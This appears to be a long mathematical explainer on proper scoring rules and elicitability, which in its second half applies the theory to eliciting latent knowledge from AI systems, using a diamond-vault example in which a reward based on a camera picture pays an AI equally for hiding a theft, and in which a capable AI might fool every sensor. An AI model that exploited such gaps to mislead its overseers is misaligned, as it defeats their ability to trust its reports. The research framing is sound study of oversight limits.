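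Suppose a forecaster thinks a dry day exactly 50% likely and rain likelier than snow. "Dry" and "rain" must have equal expected scores, because a tiny change in belief can make either one the best answer. The difference between their expected scores is linear in the belief, so if it is zero over a range of beliefs that make a dry day 50% likely, it is zero for all such beliefs. The same reasoning, applied where snow is likelier than rain, shows that "dry" and "snow" also tie for all these beliefs. A forecaster who gives dry and rain 50% each and thinks snow impossible can therefore answer "snow" without lowering their expected score.

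The asker can fix this by always asking both whether the day will be dry and whether rain or snow is more likely. Each correct answer scores 1, except that the second answer scores 0 if the day is dry. The two honest answers together determine the original property.

### The most likely value

Statisticians call the most likely value the *mode*. When there are finitely many outcomes, it is easy to elicit: ask for a guess, pay 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected score of a guess is the probability the forecaster gives it, so the best guess is the most likely outcome. In the triangle this is the power diagram whose points are the three corners, with equal weights. A forecaster with two equally likely favourites can name either one. (If the definition demands a single correct report for every belief, these ties alone are enough to rule out any property with finitely many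 values, as Brehmer and Strokorb note.)

For a continuous outcome, such as tomorrow's exact temperature, the mode is the point where the probability density peaks. A score that rewards only a correct guess can't elicit it, because each exact value has probability zero and so every guess has an expected score of zero. The mode's level sets are still convex, since mixing two densities that both peak at 10 degrees gives another that peaks at 10 degrees. Convexity therefore left open whether some other score would work. In 2014, Claudio Heinrich proved in *The mode functional is not elicitable* that no score does.

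Heinrich's proof used densities with a tall peak so narrow that it holds almost no probability, and real beliefs may not look like that. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) showed in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* that no scoring rule elicits the mode even if every allowed density is continuous and has a single hump.

The argument considers two possible reports, x₁ and a larger one, x₂, and any interval that contains both. If the forecaster's density is almost flat over the interval, with a very slight peak at x₁, then x₁ must have a better expected score than x₂. If the slight peak is at x₂ instead, then x₂ must have the better expected score. As the peaks shrink, both densities approach the same flat density, so the two reports must have equal expected scores under that density.

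The tie holds for every interval containing both points. Extending the interval upwards from x₂ never breaks it, so the two reports must earn the same score at almost every outcome above x₂, and likewise at almost every outcome below x₁. For a given outcome, the score can therefore depend only on whether the report is too low or too high, not on how far off it is.

Suppose a score elicits the mode, and let d(y) be the extra reward it gives a report below the outcome y compared with one above it. Reports x₁ and x₂ receive different rewards only when the outcome falls between them, and the difference is then d(y). Under a uniform belief on the interval from x₁ to x₂, every point is a mode, so both reports have the same expected reward and d averages to zero there. Since x₁ and x₂ are arbitrary, d must be zero almost everywhere. The score would therefore give the same reward whatever the forecaster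 reports, so it cannot elicit the mode.

This doesn't contradict the converse that Steinwart and colleagues proved, because that result requires continuity and the mode isn't continuous. If a density has two nearly equal peaks, a tiny change can make its mode jump from one to the other. The almost flat densities in the proof have modes that can jump in the same way.

The distinction between finite and continuous outcomes matters for *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which is about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly. The paper defines an honest answer as the value the system considers most probable, which is the mode. Heinrich's paper is in its references, but his theorem does not rule out eliciting the mode when the possible answers form a finite list, as when a system is asked whether a piece of code is correct, which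 is the paper's example. The training reward is 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise, which is the kind of reward that works for such lists.

For a temperature that follows a bell curve, "most probable" would have to mean the peak of the density. Heinrich's theorem would apply if the system's beliefs could take any shape, but if they were always bell curves, the peak would equal the mean, and squared error would elicit it.

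An asker who wants the mode of a continuous outcome can elicit an approximation to it. A score of 1 if the outcome lands within a distance ε of the report, and 0 otherwise, elicits the midpoint of the interval of width 2ε that has the highest probability. For a belief with a single highest peak, this midpoint approaches the mode as ε shrinks. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, describe Heinrich's test of this method on samples from a density with two peaks, one slightly higher than the other. He ran 1,000 trials for each of six values of ε. For every ε, the estimate was nearer to the true mode than to the lower peak in at most 438 trials, which is worse than picking a peak by coin toss, and the results were worst when ε was below 0.1. Dearborn and Frongillo found that the estimates were about as bad at locating the midpoint itself,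 even though a score elicits it. A forecaster who knows the distribution can therefore report an elicitable quantity correctly, but a sample of reasonable size may not be enough to estimate it well.

### Asking for two numbers

The variance has an easy repair. It equals E[Y²] − (E[Y])², and both expected values are elicitable. So ask for two numbers, m for the mean and s for the expected square, and pay

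−(m − y)² − (s − y²)².

Each report affects only its own term of the score, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting both honestly. The forecaster from earlier, who expects 0, 5 or 30 millimetres of rain with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, reports 8 for the mean and 190 for the mean of the square. The asker then computes the variance as 190 − 8² = 126.

The forecaster could also report the mean and variance directly, since either pair determines the other. This succeeds where reporting the variance alone fails because the two forecasters who were certain of 0 and of 1 no longer have to give the same report. One reports a mean of 0 and the other a mean of 1, so Osband's theorem places no constraint on the report for their mixture.

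Frongillo and Kash give a recipe that covers many more cases. The forecaster makes an ordinary report a, which earns an ordinary score s(a, y), and also states a number t, the score they expect that report to get. The payment is

g(t) + g′(t)(s(a, y) − t)

where g is strictly convex and increasing. For a fixed a, this is the tangent formula that elicits a mean, with s(a, y) in place of the outcome. The best t is therefore the true expected score of a, and stating it makes the expected payment g(t). Because g is increasing, the forecaster then wants the report a with the highest expected score.

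The variance fits this recipe because it is the expected squared error of the best possible point forecast. Let s be minus the squared error, write the claimed score as −v, and choose g(t) = −log(−t). The payment becomes

1 − log v − (a − y)²/v.

The forecaster does best by reporting the mean as a and the variance as v, provided the variance isn't zero. For our rain forecaster, the expected payment with a = 8 is −4.84 at v = 126 and −4.87 at v = 100. Apart from constants, the payment is the logarithmic score of a forecaster who reports a bell curve with mean a and variance v, but it elicits the mean and variance even when the forecaster's belief has a very different shape.

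*Value at risk* is the quantile of the loss that the bank has only a 10% chance of exceeding. Fissler and Ziegel proved in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that value at risk and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair under mild conditions. This was surprising because in every earlier case, as with the variance, a one-to-one formula connected the pair to quantities that are elicitable separately, and Frongillo and Kash had conjectured that such a formula exists in general.

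Frongillo and Kash later found their recipe by studying Fissler and Ziegel's score. Applied to losses at the 10% level, with z for the reported value at risk and e for the reported expected shortfall, the recipe can give

1 − log e − [z + 10·max(y − z, 0)]/e

when expected shortfall is positive. The expected value of the square bracket is lowest when z is the value at risk, and that lowest value is the expected shortfall. The first bank above should report the pair (10, 10), the second (0, 10) and their mixture (10, 12.5). The two numbers depend on each other, however. If the second bank wrongly gives its value at risk as 10, the bracket's expected value rises from 10 to 15, and so does the best report of e. An honest expected shortfall is the best report only alongside an honest value at risk.

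Regulators want such a score so they can check banks' risk forecasts against later losses and see whether the banks hold enough capital. Frongillo and Waggoner therefore consider the Fissler–Ziegel result good news.

### How many numbers does a property take?

Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced *elicitation complexity*, which measures how far a property is from being elicitable. A property's elicitation complexity is the fewest real numbers that the asker must elicit together to compute it. The variance has a complexity of at most 2, since it can be computed from the mean and the expected square.

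Taken literally, this definition gives every property complexity 1. A single real number has infinitely many digits, enough to store several others. For example, 0.37 and 0.52 can be interleaved as 0.3572. Frongillo and Kash point out that one number can encode an entire distribution this way. The asker could decode the distribution, score it with a strictly proper scoring rule, and compute any property from it. To prevent this, they require the elicited numbers to have an identification function, with one equation for each number. Expected values, quantiles and expectiles meet this requirement under the usual conditions, but the digit encoding does not.

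With this restriction, the variance can't be elicited with one number, because any elicited number that determined the variance would also have to reveal the mean. If two beliefs gave the same number but had different means, their mixture would give that number too, by Osband's theorem, so all three would have the same variance. But mixing two beliefs with equal variances and different means always raises the variance.

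So all the beliefs that give one value of this number share a mean. They form a slice of the set of all beliefs, cut out by one linear equation, and so do all the beliefs with that mean. The first slice lies inside the second and has the same dimension, so the two are the same slice. Everyone with a given mean would then have the same variance. But our rain forecaster has a mean of 8 and a variance of 126, while someone certain of 8 millimetres has a variance of 0. Eliciting the variance therefore takes exactly two numbers.

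Frongillo and Kash turn this into a general bound. If a property takes k numbers, the best expected score of a forecaster who reports it takes k + 1, unless one can compute that score from the property itself. Their results and those of Dearborn and Frongillo include the following, for suitably rich classes of beliefs:

| Property | Elicitable by itself? | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | 1 |
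| Square of the mean | No | 1 |
| Variance | No | 2 |
| Expected shortfall at one level | No | 2 |
| Weighted average of expected shortfalls at k levels | No | k + 1 |
| Probability of the most likely of n outcomes | No | 2 |
| Entropy, with n possible outcomes | No | n − 1 |
| Mode of a continuous outcome | No | Infinitely many |
| Midpoint of the most probable interval of fixed width | Yes | Infinitely many |

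The probability of the most likely outcome measures how confident the forecaster is in their best guess. It can't be elicited alone, because an equal mixture of a 60% forecast of rain and a 60% forecast of a dry day gives each outcome only 50%. But the asker can elicit the guess and the confidence together. With g(t) = t², Frongillo and Kash's recipe gives a score of 2t − t² for a correct guess and −t² for a wrong one, where t is the stated confidence. Frongillo and Kash had to widen their class slightly here, because a guess from a finite list has no identification function. Entropy, a measure of overall uncertainty, is also a single number, but eliciting it takes as many numbers as eliciting the whole distribution.

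The mode of a continuous outcome can't be computed from any finite list of such numbers. Dearborn and Frongillo suppose that k numbers are enough and build a density out of k + 2 separate bumps of nearly equal height. Keeping the k reported numbers fixed imposes only k linear equations on the k + 2 heights, so we can raise some bumps and lower others until a different one is the tallest. This changes the mode without changing the reports, so no formula can recover the mode from the reports. They prove the same for mixtures of bell curves, where the bumps overlap.

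The last row of the table shows a limit of this way of counting. A rule that scores 1 when the outcome is near the report elicits the midpoint with a single number. But the midpoint can jump abruptly, as the mode can, and has no identification function, so it falls outside the class that Frongillo and Kash count. They suggest that the infinite figure reflects how hard such a score is to optimise in practice.

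Frongillo and Waggoner's 2024 list of open problems included the complexity of the mode when every possible belief has a single peak. It also included the complexity of the expected nth power of the outcome's signed distance from its mean, for which n numbers are enough but fewer might do.

### The largest possible outcome

An engineer designing a dam may care more about the highest possible river level than the average level. Suppose this maximum is 10 metres under belief P and 20 metres under belief Q. Any mixture of P and Q that gives Q some weight, however small, has a maximum of 20 metres. Brehmer and Strokorb study properties like this, where the value for a mixture is always the larger of the two original values. Another example is the index of regular variation, which describes how quickly the probability of extreme outcomes falls off.

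Mixing two beliefs that each have a maximum of 20 gives another belief with a maximum of 20, so the level sets of the maximum are convex. Brehmer and Strokorb use a different argument to show that no scoring rule can elicit the maximum. Suppose P has a maximum of 10 and Q has a maximum of 20. A report of 10 must have a strictly better expected score than a report of 20 under P, and a strictly worse one under Q. As the weight moves from P to Q, the difference between the two expected scores changes linearly from one sign to the other, so at some mixture the two reports tie. But that mixture has a maximum of 20, so a report of 20 should have a strictly better expected score there, which contradicts the tie.

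Brehmer and Strokorb prove that unbounded properties of this kind have infinite complexity, meaning that no finite list of numbers is enough to elicit them, if each number in the list is elicitable on its own and changes continuously as beliefs are mixed.

Even asking for the whole distribution gives a forecaster only a weak incentive to report the maximum truthfully. Suppose the engineer's adviser is certain that the river will stay below 10 metres but reports a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will reach 20. Under the quadratic score for the event "above 10 metres", the penalty for this lie is 0.001², or one millionth. If the adviser reported a chance of one in a million instead, the penalty would be a millionth of that, and the reported maximum would still be 20. Brehmer and Strokorb show that the penalty for misreporting the maximum can be made arbitrarily small under every proper scoring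 rule with finite expected scores. Multiplying the payments by a constant increases the penalty for any particular lie, but it doesn't set a minimum penalty for getting the maximum wrong.

### Reporting the whole distribution

That caveat is about the size of the incentive, and a strict incentive still exists. From a distribution elicited with a strictly proper scoring rule, the asker can compute the variance, the expected shortfall, the mode or the maximum. Reporting the whole distribution therefore removes every obstacle of the kind described so far. (A payment based on several independent observations of the outcome removes some of them too, with a shorter report.)

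A forecaster can report a full distribution over n possible outcomes with n − 1 numbers, because the last probability follows from the others. For a real-valued outcome Y, Frongillo and Kash have the forecaster state the probability that Y is at most q, for every rational number q. They score each probability with the quadratic score and add up the scores with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which keeps the total finite. The list of probabilities is infinite, but it determines the distribution completely because the rational numbers are dense in the real line.

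In practice, people usually report a distribution by picking one from a family described by a few parameters, and then the choice of score matters again. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, study what happens when no member of the family is exactly right. One of their examples is the Poisson family, a standard model for counts in which the variance always equals the mean. Suppose a Poisson model has to describe our rain forecaster's belief, which has a mean of 8, an expected square of 190 and therefore a variance of 126. A score that evaluates only the mean selects the Poisson distribution with mean and variance 8, while one that evaluates only the expected square selects the distribution with mean and variance 13.3. Scores that combine the two give answers that depend on the weights, and in Hu and Kash's simulations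 the best estimate of the target property often came from setting one of the weights to zero.

This problem does not arise if the family of distributions is flexible enough to include the forecaster's belief, because every strictly proper scoring rule then selects the same distribution. That distribution covers only the scored outcome, so even a complete forecast of how a patient's cough will develop does not necessarily include the doctor's opinion of what caused it.

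## Why a score reaches only beliefs about the scored outcome

Savage's doctor has an opinion about what caused the cough, but the patient can observe only whether the cough has gone by Friday. No payment formula based on that observation gives the doctor a strict incentive to report that opinion honestly, unless the patient already knows something about how the doctor connects causes with recoveries.

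### The hidden fact drops out of the sum

Let Z be the hidden fact and Y the outcome. The argument has three premises. First, the forecaster assigns a probability p(z, y) to each combination of values of Z and Y. Second, the asker computes the score S(r, y) from the report r and the outcome y alone. Third, the forecaster chooses a report with the highest expected score.

The second premise is hard to dispute, because nobody can enter a number into a formula without knowing it. Friedl and colleagues adopt it for AI training. In their example, the reward for an AI weather reporter can't depend directly on whether the sun shone if no instrument records sunshine.

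For any report r, the expected score is

Σ_y Σ_z p(z, y) S(r, y) = Σ_y S(r, y) [Σ_z p(z, y)] = Σ_y p(y) S(r, y).

The score S(r, y) does not depend on z, so it factors out of the inner sum. The remaining inner sum is p(y), the forecaster's overall probability for y. Two forecasters who agree on p(y) for every y therefore expect the same score from any given report, even if they disagree about Z. The same reports are therefore best for both.

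The algebra holds for any report r, whether it is one number, a thousand numbers, an essay, or a full probability distribution over Z and Y together. It also doesn't depend on how the question is worded. Follow-up questions don't help, since a plan for answering them all is just a longer report. Tossing a coin to choose between two payment formulas doesn't help either. As long as the coin has nothing to do with Z, the forecaster cares about the average of the two formulas, which again depends only on r and y.

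### A diamond and a camera

Someone wants to know whether a diamond will still be in its vault tomorrow, but will see only a picture from a camera inside the vault. This example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on getting AI systems to disclose what they know. Let Y be 1 if the picture shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster might hold either of two beliefs. Under belief A, the diamond is there with probability 0.9 and the camera shows exactly what is there. Under belief B, the diamond is certainly gone, but thieves have rigged the camera to show a fake diamond with probability 0.9.

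| Diamond | Picture | Belief A | Belief B |
|---|---|---|---|
| There | Shows a diamond | 0.9 | 0 |
| There | Shows no diamond | 0 | 0 |
| Gone | Shows a diamond | 0 | 0.9 |
| Gone | Shows no diamond | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both beliefs give a probability of 0.9 to a picture with a diamond in it. Suppose the asker says "Tell me the probability that the diamond is there" and pays the quadratic score 1 − (r − y)². Under either belief, the expected score is

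0.91 − (r − 0.9)².

A forecaster with belief A reports 0.9, which is honest. An honest forecaster with belief B would report 0 and expect a score of only 0.10, but would expect 0.91 by reporting 0.9. So this score rewards a forecaster who is sure the vault is empty for saying that the diamond is probably safe.

No choice of payments for the answers "there" and "gone", even one that pays more for bad news, makes A strictly prefer "there" while B strictly prefers "gone". For example, if "there" earns 1 when the picture shows a diamond and 0 otherwise, both forecasters expect it to earn 0.9 on average. If "gone" earns a flat 0.95, both say "gone". If it earns a flat 0.85, both say "there". At exactly 0.9, both are indifferent.

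Asking for two numbers, as one does to elicit the variance, doesn't help either. If the asker elicits the probability that the picture will show a diamond, both forecasters will say 0.9. But if the second number is about the diamond itself, the best answer for A is also the best answer for B.

### What the outcome distribution determines

Azrieli and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all such cases. In their leading example, a pharmaceutical company has studied what fraction of the population a new drug helps. A regulator wants the company's opinion of that fraction but can test the drug on only one patient. If the regulator ties the company's payment to that patient's result, it can elicit only how likely the company thinks a positive result is.

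A *partition* represents information by sorting all possible beliefs into groups so that each belief belongs to exactly one. Learning the information means learning which group contains the forecaster's belief. The forecaster reports a complete belief, including beliefs about the hidden fact. A payment formula elicits the partition if an honest report is never worse than any other and is strictly better than reporting a belief from a different group. The forecaster may be indifferent between an honest report and another belief from the same group.

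Beliefs can be partitioned into groups, with two beliefs in the same group exactly when they give the same probabilities to the outcomes. In the vault example, there is one group for each probability that the picture will show a diamond, and A and B are both in the 0.9 group. By Theorem 1, a partition is elicitable if and only if it is this one or can be formed by merging some of its groups.

The answer to "Is the picture more likely than not to show a diamond?" is elicitable because it is yes for every group above 0.5 and no for the rest. A and B have different answers to "Is the diamond more likely than not to be there?" even though both are in the 0.9 group, so that answer isn't elicitable.

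Azrieli and colleagues also give an extreme case, in which the regulator receives the true result of the drug trial with probability one half and the opposite result otherwise. Every belief about the drug then implies a probability of one half that the regulator receives a positive result. All beliefs therefore fall into a single group, and the regulator can elicit nothing.

The "only if" half of the theorem follows from the sum above. Suppose some payment formula made reporting A strictly better than reporting B for a forecaster who believes A. Each report has the same expected payment for a forecaster who believes B, so reporting A would be strictly better for that forecaster too, and the formula would not make honesty best.

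For the "if" half, Azrieli and colleagues construct a payment formula that separates all the groups. They first choose a list of events E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on, each of which is a set of outcomes, such that the probabilities of these events determine the whole outcome distribution. For rainfall, the events "at most q millimetres" will do, as they did for eliciting a whole distribution. The forecaster reports a complete belief, and the asker works out the probability λ(Eᵢ) that it implies for each event. The asker then draws one event at random, giving every event on the list some chance, and pays

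1 − (λ(Eᵢ) − 1)² if the event happened, and 1 − λ(Eᵢ)² if it did not.

This is the quadratic score for a randomly chosen yes-or-no question. The forecaster doesn't know which event the asker will draw, so getting any probability wrong lowers the expected payment. A report is therefore best exactly when it implies the right probability for every event, and so the right outcome distribution. An asker who dislikes lotteries can instead pay the weighted average of the scores for all the events.

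In the vault example, it is enough to consider one event, that the picture shows a diamond. A forecaster who believes B can report all of it, including that the diamond was stolen, and earn 0.91 on average. The same forecaster would also earn 0.91 on average by reporting A.

### How much of the belief is out of reach

A belief about the vault assigns probabilities to the four combinations of whether the diamond is there and whether the picture shows one. Since these add up to 1, three numbers determine them. The distribution of the picture takes only one number, which leaves two: the probability that the diamond is there if the picture shows one, and the probability that it is there if the picture doesn't. The diamond's owner would like to know these after looking at the picture, but no score based on the picture can elicit them. Azrieli and colleagues use the same kind of count to show that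 an asker can't elicit the full belief about a hidden fact with more possible values than the outcome.

Moving 0.9 of probability from the first row of the table to the third turns A into B. From any starting belief, a similar move of any size leaves the picture's distribution unchanged, as long as no probability becomes negative. The groups are therefore parallel flat slices through the space of beliefs.

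When the asker will see which item on a finite list is correct, paying 1 for a right guess elicits the item the forecaster thinks most likely. Azrieli and colleagues prove that if the list describes something hidden, eliciting the most likely item takes as much data as eliciting the entire belief. Suppose a forecaster thinks all four rows of the table are equally likely. Moving a little probability from the first row to the third makes the third row the most likely, and moving it the other way makes the first row the most likely. In both cases the picture still has a 50% chance of showing a diamond, so no score can separate the two beliefs. The same argument works whenever some change in belief leaves the probabilities of what the asker will see unchanged, which is the case whenever the asker can't elicit the entire belief.

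### Why a longer report repairs one limit but not the other

A score can't elicit the variance or a belief about the missing diamond from a single reported number. It can elicit the variance if forecasters also report the mean, because forecasters with the same variance but different means make different predictions about the outcome, and a score can reward them for different reports. But A and B make the same predictions about the outcome, so asking them more questions can't separate them.

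The beliefs that give the diamond a 90% chance of being in the vault form a convex set, since any mixture of two such beliefs also gives it 90%, so a lack of convexity does not explain why a score would fail to elicit this probability. The probability is an expected value, which is about as easy to elicit as a property can be. If the asker could open the vault tomorrow, the quadratic score would elicit it as a single number.

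According to Azrieli and colleagues, work on properties limits what the forecaster may report and assumes that the asker eventually sees everything relevant, whereas their own work lets the forecaster report anything and limits what the asker sees. "Elicitable" therefore has two meanings. The variance of tomorrow's rainfall isn't elicitable as a single number, but it is in Azrieli and colleagues' sense, because the outcome distribution determines it. The probability that the diamond is there isn't elicitable in either sense when the asker sees only the picture.

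Both limits apply to some quantities. Suppose the asker wants the forecaster's variance for the diamond's weight, but the camera can't weigh anything. Weighing the diamond tomorrow would make its weight part of the outcome, but the asker would still need two numbers from the forecaster to get the variance.

### Bets that nobody can settle

Bruno de Finetti, the Italian statistician who helped found the subjective school of probability, went further. He held that probabilities were a person's degrees of expectation and that only verifiable events had them. Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* explains how this view is connected with betting. De Finetti tested whether a person's probabilities fit together by asking whether a set of bets at those probabilities could guarantee a loss. Someone who gives 0.9 to "the diamond is there" and also 0.9 to "the diamond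 is gone" would pay $1.80 for two tickets, one on each claim, when exactly one of them will pay $1. But if nobody can ever find out where the diamond is, the bets can't be settled, and the test can't distinguish sensible probabilities from absurd ones.

De Finetti later preferred a version of Brier's score to betting, because people betting against a bookmaker can have a strategic reason to misstate their probabilities. Berkovitz argues that this score does not remove the difficulty with unverifiable events.

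De Finetti also wanted the parties to a bet to fix in advance what would verify or disprove an event. *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event* (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2014) formalizes this requirement. It calls a proposition "inaccessible" if the bettor can never reach a state of information that settles it, and gives every such proposition a probability of 0. This makes sense if a probability is the price of a ticket, since a ticket that nobody can ever cash is worthless. But if a diamond was left in a vault that nobody can ever inspect, "the diamond is there" and "the diamond is gone" would both get 0. Those numbers can't be anyone's actual opinion about the diamond, because one of the two propositions must be true.

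The argument about scores doesn't require de Finetti's view of probability. The doctor may be 80% sure that a bacterium caused the cough, have good reasons for thinking so, and choose a treatment accordingly. The argument implies only that a payment based on Friday's cough can't, by itself, give the doctor a strict reason to say "80%".

### Forecasters who tell the truth anyway

An indifferent forecaster may still be honest. People give strangers correct directions without being paid, and a doctor on a fixed salary may say what caused a cough. The theorem allows for this, since honest reports are among the best under the payment formula above. But the honesty has to come from the forecaster's character or habits, because the score gives no reason for it. Astral Codex Ten makes this point about an AI that earns equal rewards for telling the truth and for saying what the questioner believes.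 The AI has no reason to prefer either and could choose at random.

A small bribe can also break a tie. Suppose a thief offers the forecaster one cent to say that the diamond is safe. If honesty had even a slight advantage in expected score, the asker could multiply all the scores until that advantage outweighed the bribe. Here the advantage is zero, so multiplying the scores does not help. The asker could offer two cents for saying that the diamond is gone, but a forecaster with belief A would want the two cents as well.

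### Adding cameras

An asker can learn more by installing a second camera, which makes the outcome Y a pair of pictures. Fewer beliefs assign the same probabilities to the pair than to the first picture alone. Suppose the forecaster thinks the thieves rigged only the first camera. The second camera would always show an empty vault, so the two pictures would disagree with probability 0.9. Under belief A they never disagree, so a score based on both pictures can distinguish the two beliefs. It still can't distinguish A from the belief that the thieves rigged both cameras to show the same fake.

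Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them because a sufficiently capable AI system might find a plan that fools all of them. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI system that is supposed to guard it.

Inspecting the hidden fact directly works better, and the asker can do it rarely. Suppose an inspector opens the vault with probability 1%, whatever the forecaster reports. If the inspector opens it, the asker pays 1 − (r − z)², where z is 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it isn't. Otherwise the asker pays nothing. A forecaster with belief B expects 0.01 from the honest report of 0, and 0.0019 from a report of 0.9. Multiplying the payments by 100 makes the incentive as strong as if inspection were certain. The forecaster must believe that the inspection might happen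 and that no fake diamond would fool the inspector. This method can't be used for the patient who never has a swab, because there is no result to inspect.

Another way to change the outcome is *peer prediction*, which Frongillo and Waggoner describe as comparing forecasters' reports with each other when nobody can observe the truth. The other forecasters' reports then serve as Y. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which people estimated the box-office revenue of Australian films and earned more the closer they came to the median estimate. A payment like this rewards people for predicting what the others will say.

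### Ruling out some beliefs

The last way around the argument is to assume that the forecaster could not hold both A and B. Suppose the asker is sure that the forecaster trusts the camera completely. The forecaster's probability that the diamond is there then equals their probability that the picture will show one, so the quadratic score elicits both. In general, an assumption about the forecaster's beliefs is strong enough if any two beliefs it allows with the same outcome distribution also give the same value for the quantity the asker wants. The asker can then elicit the outcome distribution and calculate the quantity from it.

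Such an assumption changes what the asker can infer from a report, but it doesn't let a score depend directly on the hidden fact. A similar limit applies to ordinary scoring rules when the asker knows that the forecaster's belief comes from some limited set, such as the bell curves. Frongillo and Kash (2012) prove in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* that every scoring rule that is proper for the limited set extends to one that is also proper for all mixtures of its members. Ruling out the mixtures therefore gives the asker no new proper rules.

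If the asker wrongly assumes that the forecaster trusts the camera, they may get no warning. A forecaster with belief B, asked for the probability that the diamond is there and paid by the quadratic score, reports 0.9, just as someone who trusts the camera might. The asker can't detect the mistake from the picture, because beliefs A and B give the same probability that it will show a diamond. The asker's confidence that the diamond is probably there then rests entirely on the assumption.

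The asker doesn't need to trust the camera completely. Even if the camera is often wrong, the asker can recover the probability that the diamond is there, as long as the asker and the forecaster agree on how often the camera shows a diamond when one is there and how often it shows one when the vault is empty, and these two rates differ.

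## Hidden facts with a known statistical link to the outcome

Suppose the patient with the cough buys a home test for bacterial infections. According to the box, the test is right 95% of the time, whether a bacterium or a virus caused the cough, and the doctor accepts that figure. Let Z be 1 if a bacterium is the cause and 0 if a virus is, and let Y be 1 if the test comes back positive and 0 if negative. Although nobody will ever observe Z, a payment based on Y can give the doctor a strict incentive to honestly report the probability that Z is 1.

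A test comes back positive 95% of the time when a patient has a certain bacterium and 5% of the time otherwise. A doctor who is 80% sure that the patient has the bacterium expects a positive test with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, and so reports 0.77 under the ordinary quadratic score for the test result. In general, a doctor who gives the bacterium probability p reports 0.05 + 0.9p, so the patient can subtract 0.05 from the report and divide by 0.9 to recover p, which is 0.8 in this case.

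The patient can also build this correction into the payment and ask for the probability of a bacterium directly. To do that, replace the test result y with a number w(y):

w(1) = 0.95/0.9 ≈ 1.056 and w(0) = −0.05/0.9 ≈ −0.056.

If a bacterium is the cause, the average of w is (0.95 × 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.05)/0.9 = 1. If a virus is the cause, it is (0.05 × 0.95 − 0.95 × 0.05)/0.9 = 0. So w is equal to Z on average, whatever Z is. Now pay

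2r·w(y) − r²

for a report of r. The doctor's expected payment is 2rp − r², which equals p² − (r − p)² and is highest at r = p. A report of 0.8 earns 1.05 if the test is positive and −0.73 if it is negative, which comes to 0.64 on average for the doctor who believes 0.8. A report of 0.5 would earn only 0.55.

### Unbiased estimators

The two accuracy figures make up a *measurement model*, which gives the probability of each outcome for each value of the hidden fact. Suppose the asker wants the forecaster's mean of some quantity g(Z). A function w of the outcome is an *unbiased estimator* of g(Z) if, for every value z of the hidden fact, the average of w(Y) given Z = z is g(z). Azrieli and colleagues prove that the mean of g(Z) is elicitable whenever such a w exists. The reason is that averaging w(Y) over the outcomes gives the same number as averaging g(Z) over the hidden fact:

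Σ_y p(y) w(y) = Σ_z p(z) g(z).

The left-hand side is an ordinary mean of something the asker will observe, and squared error elicits means.

For a yes-or-no fact and a yes-or-no outcome, let a be the probability of Y = 1 when Z = 0, and b its probability when Z = 1. The estimator is then

w(y) = (y − a)/(b − a).

This works even without a test, using only whether the cough lasts until Friday, provided the patient and the doctor agree on how the cause affects recovery. Suppose they agree that the cough has a 40% chance of lasting until Friday if a virus caused it and a 70% chance if a bacterium did. Then w is 2 if the cough is still there on Friday and −4/3 if it has gone, and the same payment formula elicits the probability that a bacterium caused the cough.

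The formula fails only if a = b, as with a test that is right half the time or a drug trial whose result is reversed half the time. The patient and the regulator could elicit nothing with these. But a test that is always wrong is as useful as a perfect one.

When the outcome has finitely many possible values, an unbiased estimator is also necessary. Suppose an allergy is a third possible cause, and the test comes back positive for half of allergic patients. To elicit the probability of a bacterium, w would have to average 1 for a bacterium and 0 for each of the other causes. The bacterium and the virus already fix w(1) and w(0) at the values above, which make w average 0.5 for an allergy, so no suitable w exists. If a doctor who thinks all three causes possible moves 0.1 of probability from the bacterium and 0.1 from the virus to the allergy, the chance of a positive test changes by −0.095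 − 0.005 + 0.1 = 0. This changes the doctor's probability of a bacterium without changing the distribution of the test result, so no score based on the result can elicit that probability. Such a score can elicit the probability of a bacterium plus half the probability of an allergy.

Azrieli and colleagues' proof generalizes this step. If no w averages to g, linear algebra shows that some shift in belief changes the mean of g but not the probability of any outcome. The argument requires a finite list of outcomes, and the converse can fail if the list is infinite.

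### One serial number

The German tank problem is a textbook exercise that grew out of attempts to estimate military production in the Second World War. An army has N tanks, numbered from 1 to N, and someone sees the serial number of one tank picked uniformly at random. Seeing number 60 proves that there are at least 60 tanks and makes very large totals less plausible, but the total remains very uncertain.

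A payment based on that one number is enough to elicit an analyst's entire belief about N. To elicit the probability that N is at most 100, Azrieli and colleagues set w to 1 for serial numbers up to 100, to −100 for number 101, and to 0 for anything higher. If there are 100 tanks or fewer, w is always 1. If there are 250, 100 of the serial numbers give 1, one gives −100 and the rest give 0, so the average is 0. The average is also 0 for every other total above 100. The same method works for every cut-off, so the asker can combine the scores to elicit the whole belief, as for a full distribution of rainfall.

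The hundred 1s and the single −100 cancel because we assume that every tank is equally likely to turn up. If new tanks go to the front first, the cancellation fails.

Another of Azrieli and colleagues' examples shows that what an asker can elicit can depend heavily on the measurement model. Suppose a patient's response to a drug depends linearly on age and weight, plus an error that follows a bell curve. One patient's result is then enough to elicit the analyst's complete belief about the size of each effect and the spread of the errors. If the asker leaves the shape of the error distribution open, one result elicits only the mean of each effect.

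### Noise that ruins an estimate but not an incentive

In 1951, the statistician David Blackwell proposed the standard way to compare sources of data. One source is more informative than another if adding noise to the first can imitate the second. A perfect test is more informative than the 95% test, because flipping 5% of its results at random imitates the 95% test. Adding noise to the 95% test can't imitate the perfect test, and a statistician estimating something should always prefer the perfect test.

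Azrieli and colleagues compare sources by what they can elicit instead, and on that comparison the two tests are equal. The matrix that adds the noise is

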